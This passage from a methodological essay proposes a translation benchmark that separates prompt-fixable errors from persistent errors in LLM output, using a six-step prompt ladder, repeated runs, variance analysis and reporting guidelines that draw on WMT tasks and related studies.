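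On the WMT texts, both methods show gains from reasoning for the three larger models, so some of the errors these models made without reasoning were failures to use knowledge they already had. DeepSeek's gain under TransRubric deserves some caution, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is also one of that method's two judges.

The results for the Mandarin pairs are much less certain. Reasoning raised Gemma 4 31B's TransRubric score by 22 points but made no difference to its GEMBA score. The GEMBA judge may be too weak in Tibetan or Uyghur to detect a better translation, or the TransRubric judges may be scoring something other than accuracy. Readers of these languages would have to compare the outputs to find out.

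Gemma 4 E4B, a much smaller model, barely improved on either set of texts under either method. Missing knowledge or poor reasoning would explain this. Asking the model directly about the words it mistranslated would help show which is the cause.

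## How a benchmark can separate the two kinds of error

A benchmark can separate errors that a better prompt fixes from persistent ones by testing the same models on the same passages with increasingly specific prompts, and running each prompt several times. Researchers have already tried most parts of this design separately.

### A ladder of prompts

These six steps would suit English financial headlines for a mainland Chinese newspaper:

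| Step | Prompt |
|---|---|
| 1. Plain | Translate the following English text into Chinese |
| 2. Output only | Adds "Give only the translation" |
| 3. Variety | Replaces "Chinese" with "Mandarin Chinese in simplified characters, as written in mainland China" |
| 4. Brief and glossary | Adds the text type, publication, readers and purpose, and the required names and terms |
| 5. Examples | Adds five sample translations of similar headlines |
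| 6. Revision | Returns the step 5 translation with the source and asks for a better one |

Each step keeps everything from the step before, so the difference in score between neighboring steps measures what the new text contributed. Step 4 adds two things at once, so a tester needs an extra version without the glossary to tell which one helped. Rewording step 1 without adding instructions also shows how much wording alone can change the score.

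Everything else about the request has to stay the same. *In the Blind* (2026) describes a baseline prompt containing only the WMT organisers' instruction and the source document. The fuller prompt adds the researchers' own guidance, so they can attribute any difference to that guidance. The revision step also has to repeat the earlier instructions. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, the Amsterdam team asks the model to translate the text again "to make it better" and repeats the instruction to give one translation and nothing else.

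Qian and Scherrer ran something close to the first two steps on 66,000 passages in 22 language pairs. They also tried a prompt with no instruction, only the names of the two languages as labels. A simple program flagged outputs that contained explanations or were in the wrong language. These are the results for six of their 12 models:

| Model | Labels only | Plain request | Output only |
|---|---|---|---|
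| Gemma 3 27B | 97.3% | 99.7% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.6% | 69.5% | 7.1% |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 16.6% | 31.7% | 3.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 55.6% | 28.1% | 9.1% |
| T5Gemma XL | 46.3% | 27.6% | 17.4% |
| Qwen 3 30B Instruct | 4.0% | 3.3% | 3.3% |

A plain request for only the translation removed nearly all of Gemma's added text but left a good deal in T5Gemma's outputs. Compared with the labels, this request made Llama's outputs messier and Qwen 2.5's cleaner. Llama's outputs look cleaner than Qwen 2.5's with the labels, but the order reverses with the plain request.

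Nine of the 12 models had rates between 3.2% and 4.2% under the output-only prompt. Such different models probably don't all add text at the same rate, so much of that 3% may be false alarms, for example from passages that happen to contain the word "explanation".

### Passages and repeated runs

The tester should write and choose the prompts using one set of passages and report results on another. Otherwise, part of the winning prompt's score may come from luck on those passages. Arcan took sample translations from one part of a public test set and scored the models on another part.

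Dividing news material by story is safer, because a headline and a paragraph about the same event share names and terms. The headlines from Fu and colleagues' study would be adequate for choosing prompts, but the final test needs newer articles because current models may have seen those headlines in training.

Repeated runs show how much the output varies for the same prompt. At WMT in 2025, Kocmi and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most probable token each time. This makes results easier to reproduce, but it gives only one output per prompt, and a trivial change in wording may produce a different one. Five runs at the model's usual temperature, each in a new conversation, give a better idea of what users will see.

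### Scoring each output twice

The benchmark scores the whole output, then the translation alone. For both scores, the annotator or judge model needs the full brief, even for outputs from the plain prompt. If the judge saw only the plain prompt at step 1, it would accept traditional characters there and reject them at step 3, so the standard would change with the prompt.

Finding added text is much easier than removing it. Qian and Scherrer's best extraction tool recovered the exact translation in 90% of artificial cases where the problem was formatting, such as a label or stray punctuation. The tool did so in only 18% of cases where the output contained notes, alternatives or other added content. It also altered 6% of translations that were already clean, and another tool altered about 40%. A benchmark should therefore run the tool only on outputs that a detector has flagged, and have people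 check a large sample of the results.

Even a careful extractor needs a rule for doubtful cases. When three language models extracted the translation from 1,100 real outputs, all three gave the same text only 41% of the time. One workable rule is to score the first complete translation when an output contains several, and to score refusals and empty outputs as zero instead of excluding them. This rule will sometimes be unfair, as with the model that corrected its own mistake about bonobos, but it applies equally to every prompt.

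A model that answers a headline instead of translating it also gets zero. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) describe an automatic check for this in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*. When adapting questions into other languages, they discarded any version that was more than 50% longer than Google Translate's or had a chrF score below 30 against it. The threshold of 30 may be too strict for Chinese headlines, since systems in the financial news study averaged only 41 to 51 chrF against the references. Using the check to pick outputs for a person to read would be safer.

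### Where the lost points go

With $S(p)$ and $T(p)$ again standing for the average scores of the whole output and of the translation alone, now on a scale from 0 to 100, the points lost under the plain prompt have three parts:

$$100-S(p_1)=\underbrace{[T(p_1)-S(p_1)]}_{\text{added text}}+\underbrace{[T(p_4)-T(p_1)]}_{\text{underspecified request}}+\underbrace{[100-T(p_4)]}_{\text{remainder}}$$

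The second part is what the model gains from knowing the variety, the readers and the required terms. The remainder is what it still loses with all that information. Examples and revision may recover some of it:

$$100-T(p_4)=[T(p_6)-T(p_4)]+[100-T(p_6)]$$

The following scores are invented. They are averages for two models over 200 headlines, with five runs per prompt.

| Step | Model A, whole | Model A, translation | Model B, whole | Model B, translation |
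|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain | 61 | 72 | 70 | 71 |
| 2. Output only | 71 | 72 | 71 | 71 |
| 3. Variety | 77 | 77 | 74 | 74 |
| 4. Brief and glossary | 84 | 84 | 78 | 78 |
| 5. Examples | 85 | 85 | 79 | 79 |
| 6. Revision | 86 | 86 | 79 | 79 |

Model A loses 39 points under the plain prompt: 11 to added text, 12 to the underspecified request and 16 to the remaining errors. Model B loses 30: 1, 7 and 22 in the same categories. A benchmark that used only the plain prompt and scored whole outputs would put Model B nine points ahead, although Model A is six points ahead when both models get a proper brief.

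The table also helps check the extraction. Asking for only the translation raised Model A's whole-output score by 10 points, and deleting the added text from its step 1 outputs raised it by 11. A large difference between these two figures would have meant that either the extraction was faulty or the instruction had changed the translation itself.

The second part may include gaps in the model's knowledge that the glossary filled. The order of the steps also matters, because examples placed before the brief would account for some of what the brief now contributes. Not all of the remainder is persistent error. Professional human translations into Chinese averaged only 82 at WMT in 2025, so a score of 100 may be unattainable.

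### How much is chance

Let $y_{mpir}$ be the score of model $m$ with prompt $p$ on passage $i$ in run $r$. A bar marks an average over every index that is missing, so $\bar y_p$ is the average for one prompt over all models, passages and runs. Each score's distance from the overall average is then

$$y_{mpir}-\bar y=(\bar y_m-\bar y)+(\bar y_p-\bar y)+(\bar y_i-\bar y)+I_{mpi}+(y_{mpir}-\bar y_{mpi})$$

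The first three terms are the effects of the model, the prompt and the passage. $I_{mpi}$ covers combinations, such as a prompt that suits one model but not another. The last term is the difference between runs of the same request. If every model gets every prompt on every passage equally often, the squares of these terms, summed over all scores, add up to the sum of the squares on the left. Dividing by the number of scores gives the variance from each source. For the translation scores of the two invented models, it might look like this:

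| Source | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 4 | 1% |
| Prompt | 22 | 6% |
| Model and prompt combined | 2 | under 1% |
| Passage | 180 | 45% |
| Passage combined with model or prompt | 112 | 28% |
| Repetition | 80 | 20% |

The average score over both models rises by 11 points from step 1 to step 6, although the prompt's share looks small because single scores depend mostly on how hard the headline is. *Synthetic Fluency* (2025), a study of translation into Irish, cites an earlier warning that rephrasing an instruction can cause "drastic changes in both absolute and relative model performance". In the table, the prompt row measures the absolute changes, and the row for model and prompt combined measures the relative ones. If the value in that second row is large, a ranking of models based on one prompt is unreliable.

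To compare two prompts for one model, the tester also needs the standard error of the average difference:

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau^2+2\sigma^2/R}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of passages, $R$ is the number of runs, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between runs, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between passages in the benefit of the better prompt. The table implies a $\sigma^2$ of 100, not 80, because five runs lie closer to their own average than to the true one. With an invented $\tau^2$ of 144, the standard error is 0.96 points. Model A's 12-point gain from step 1 to step 4 is far larger than that, but its one-point gain from the examples in step 5 could easily be chance.

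With one run per prompt, the standard error would be 1.31. Going from five runs to 20 lowers it only to 0.88, while doubling the passages to 400 lowers it to 0.68. Beyond about five runs, money is better spent on more passages.

Human scoring also adds noise. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professional translators score English–Japanese translations. Two people's scores for the same translation differed by an average of 20 points when each translation appeared alone, and by 17 when three appeared side by side. Showing three also cut the time per paragraph from 78 to 54 seconds. A benchmark could show an annotator the outputs from three prompts together, without labeling them. The combination of outputs should vary, because a translation's score fell by about half a point when a better one was on the same screen.

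### When to call an error prompt-fixable

Average scores don't show what happened to a particular error. Suppose an annotator finds that a model has translated the retailer Target as 目标公司, "target company". The tester can then run every prompt ten more times on that passage and count how often the error comes back.

| Label | Plain prompt | Later prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt-fixable | At least 8 of 10 runs | 0 of 10 under one of them, and 0 of 10 again in new runs |
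| Persistent | At least 8 of 10 runs | At least 5 of 10 under every one |
| Undecided | Any other result | Any other result |

The thresholds are a matter of judgment, but the second set of ten runs matters because, with five later prompts to choose from, the error may be absent from the first ten runs of one of them by luck. Under the full rule, an error that is equally common under all six prompts has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being labeled prompt-fixable. An error with that label may still return, since one that still occurs in 5% of runs has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 runs in a row.

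It also helps to record the first step at which each error disappears. An error that disappears at step 3 can be fixed with a few extra words in the prompt, while one that lasts until step 6 needs a second request, which costs more. Many errors won't fit clearly into either category, especially those that a better prompt makes less frequent but doesn't eliminate. They should be reported as a separate group, since counting them in either category would exaggerate what the prompt can or can't do.

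A prompt can also cause errors, as the fuller prompts for the Spanish editorials may have done. The tester therefore has to annotate the outputs of later prompts from scratch, not just look for the old errors. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the plain prompt produces 120 errors in 200 headlines, and the brief removes 70 of them but introduces 15 new ones, leaving 65. If the 70 were clumsy phrases and five of the 15 reverse a headline's meaning, an editor might still prefer the plain prompt.

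Two models, six prompts and ten runs on 100 passages give 12,000 outputs, which would take about 180 hours to check by hand at 54 seconds each. Headlines take less time than paragraphs, and a judge model could do most of the counting, because "Does this translation call Target a target company?" is an easier question than "What is wrong with this translation?" People would still need to check a sample of its answers.

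### Whether following instructions is part of translating

The ladder treats a failure to follow the brief as a fault in the translation, as WMT did in 2026. Kocmi (2026), in *WMT26 General MT shared task*, told teams that their systems could ignore the instructions attached to each sample but would be marked down for it. *ESTS at WMT26* (2026), from one of that year's teams, describes these instructions. Systems had to translate news into formal journalistic language with the HTML intact, and social media posts into an informal style with usernames, links and hashtags preserved. In JSON files, they had to translate the text but leave the labels and placeholders unchanged.

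The main argument for the rule is that a translation is right or wrong only for a given purpose. If a client asks for informal French and gets *vous*, the client has to correct the translation. The rule also removes much of the underspecification, because the system and the annotator work from the same request.

WMT limited what an instruction could require. A participant asked whether an instruction might tell the system to turn a film review into a ranked list of recommendations. Kocmi replied that none would, because the task tests "machine translation capabilities only" and the instructions just add context. Kocmi also wrote that systems that can't read instructions could compete as easily as before. That is plausible for news, where formal language is usually the default, but less so for a social media post that must sound casual or a JSON file that stops working if the system translates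 its labels.

The objection to the rule is that it combines two abilities in one score, and there is evidence that a model can keep one kind of instruction-following while losing another. Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on Spanish–English translations. Ordinary training lowered its average on general benchmarks by 11.0 points. A method that protects the weights most important for earlier abilities limited the loss to 1.7 points. Yet the protected model controlled formality and grammatical gender only about as well as the ordinarily trained one, so preserving general abilities had done little to help it follow translation instructions. In a combined score, better translations could hide this loss of control.

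Each side is right about some instructions. Instructions about script, register and terminology determine which words are correct, so it makes little sense to judge the translation without them. Instructions to return valid JSON or leave out notes concern how the translation is presented, and a developer can often fix those errors with a short program. A translation score would be easier to interpret if it included only the first group.

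*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* divides its two marks differently, counting language, register and glossary use towards the instruction mark along with format. For that mark, the judge is given only the instruction and the output. It can check that a file is valid JSON, but without the source text it can't always determine whether a glossary term belongs in the sentence, as in "Target misses sales target".

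Scoring the two kinds of error separately shows what kind of work remains. *FilBench* (2025), a test of Filipino, sorted 100 of GPT-4o's failures in translation and other writing tasks. In 47 the model wrote too much, in 34 it followed the instruction poorly, and in 19 it made things up. This breakdown suggests trying a better prompt first, whereas a single score would have suggested that GPT-4o was bad at Filipino. The researchers found that giving the model sample answers reduced the problem.

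Two scores also help people who want to publish translations without checking them. In a new WMT (2026) task on detecting error-free translations, a translation qualifies only if it has a human score of at least 85 and no marked errors. A broken instruction counts as an error, so if a post should be informal but is translated formally, the translation fails in the same way as one that reverses the meaning, even if it is otherwise faultless. With two scores, an editor could tell these failures apart.

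### How WMT collects translations

WMT has never had a standard translation prompt, according to the report on its 2025 multilingual instruction task. Some researchers use a one-line prompt, and others add instructions about nuance, grammar and culture. For the 2025 task, the organisers used a longer prompt with details that human translators usually get, and adapted it to each type of text.

In the main 2025 task, models that failed to return a whole document correctly were asked again to translate it, one paragraph at a time. GPT-4.1 translated 97% of the material as whole documents, Claude 4 68%, DeepSeek-V3 57% and Llama 3.1 8B 27%. The second attempt kept a formatting failure from ruining the score, but it also meant that some models translated most of their paragraphs without the surrounding text. If Llama translated a name inconsistently, the cause could be the model or this procedure.

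The conditions differed in other ways too. The organisers left reasoning on for Gemini 2.5 Pro and turned it off for Qwen 3 235B, to avoid errors in collecting the outputs. Research teams submitted their own translations, and a program checked that these were complete and had the right paragraph breaks, but not whether a paragraph contained a note.

For 2026, WMT (2026) planned to collect outputs from online services and popular models, with more emphasis on open ones, and to have people evaluate every system except broken ones. It planned to use side-by-side evaluation, for which Zouhar and colleagues published guidelines. Under these guidelines, annotators should mark unsupported extra text as a major error and give a score of zero to a translation in the wrong language. Added text and mistranslations therefore lower the same score.

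WMT (2026) allows custom prompts in test suites, which makes a more detailed comparison possible. Within the limit of a million tokens, a suite could include the same 200 headlines six times, once for each step of the ladder, though the revision step would need to give every system the same fixed drafts to improve. Each system would normally return one output per item, so the suite would also need duplicate items to measure how much the outputs vary by chance.

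### What to report

Readers can only repeat or reinterpret such a test if the report includes these details:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Prompt | The full text, including any system message, examples and glossary, and the judge's prompt |
| Model | The exact version, the date, and whether the tester used a chat window or a programming interface |
| Settings | Temperature, other sampling settings, reasoning mode, length limit and number of runs |
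| Extraction | The rule or tool, and the share of outputs it changed |
| Refusals | The number of refused, empty and incomplete outputs, and how they were scored |
| Retries | What triggered a second request, its wording, and how often it happened |

The model can change without the tester noticing. *Synthetic Fluency* notes that ChatGPT moved users from GPT-4 to a smaller model after 50 messages in three hours. Someone who pasted 200 headlines in one afternoon might have tested both models and reported the results under one model's name.

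Arcan also counts complete sets, missing translations and outputs that only repeat the prompt. Without these counts, a model that refuses the hardest passages can seem more accurate than one that attempts them all.

The Irish study also shows why retries matter. When ChatGPT left words untranslated, the researchers sent a second prompt that listed them and asked for the whole text again. They had already dropped the other two chatbots, Copilot and Gemini, after a pilot, because both kept adding text and often refused to translate, even after several changes to the prompt. The paper discloses all this, but readers could not have learned it from the final scores alone.
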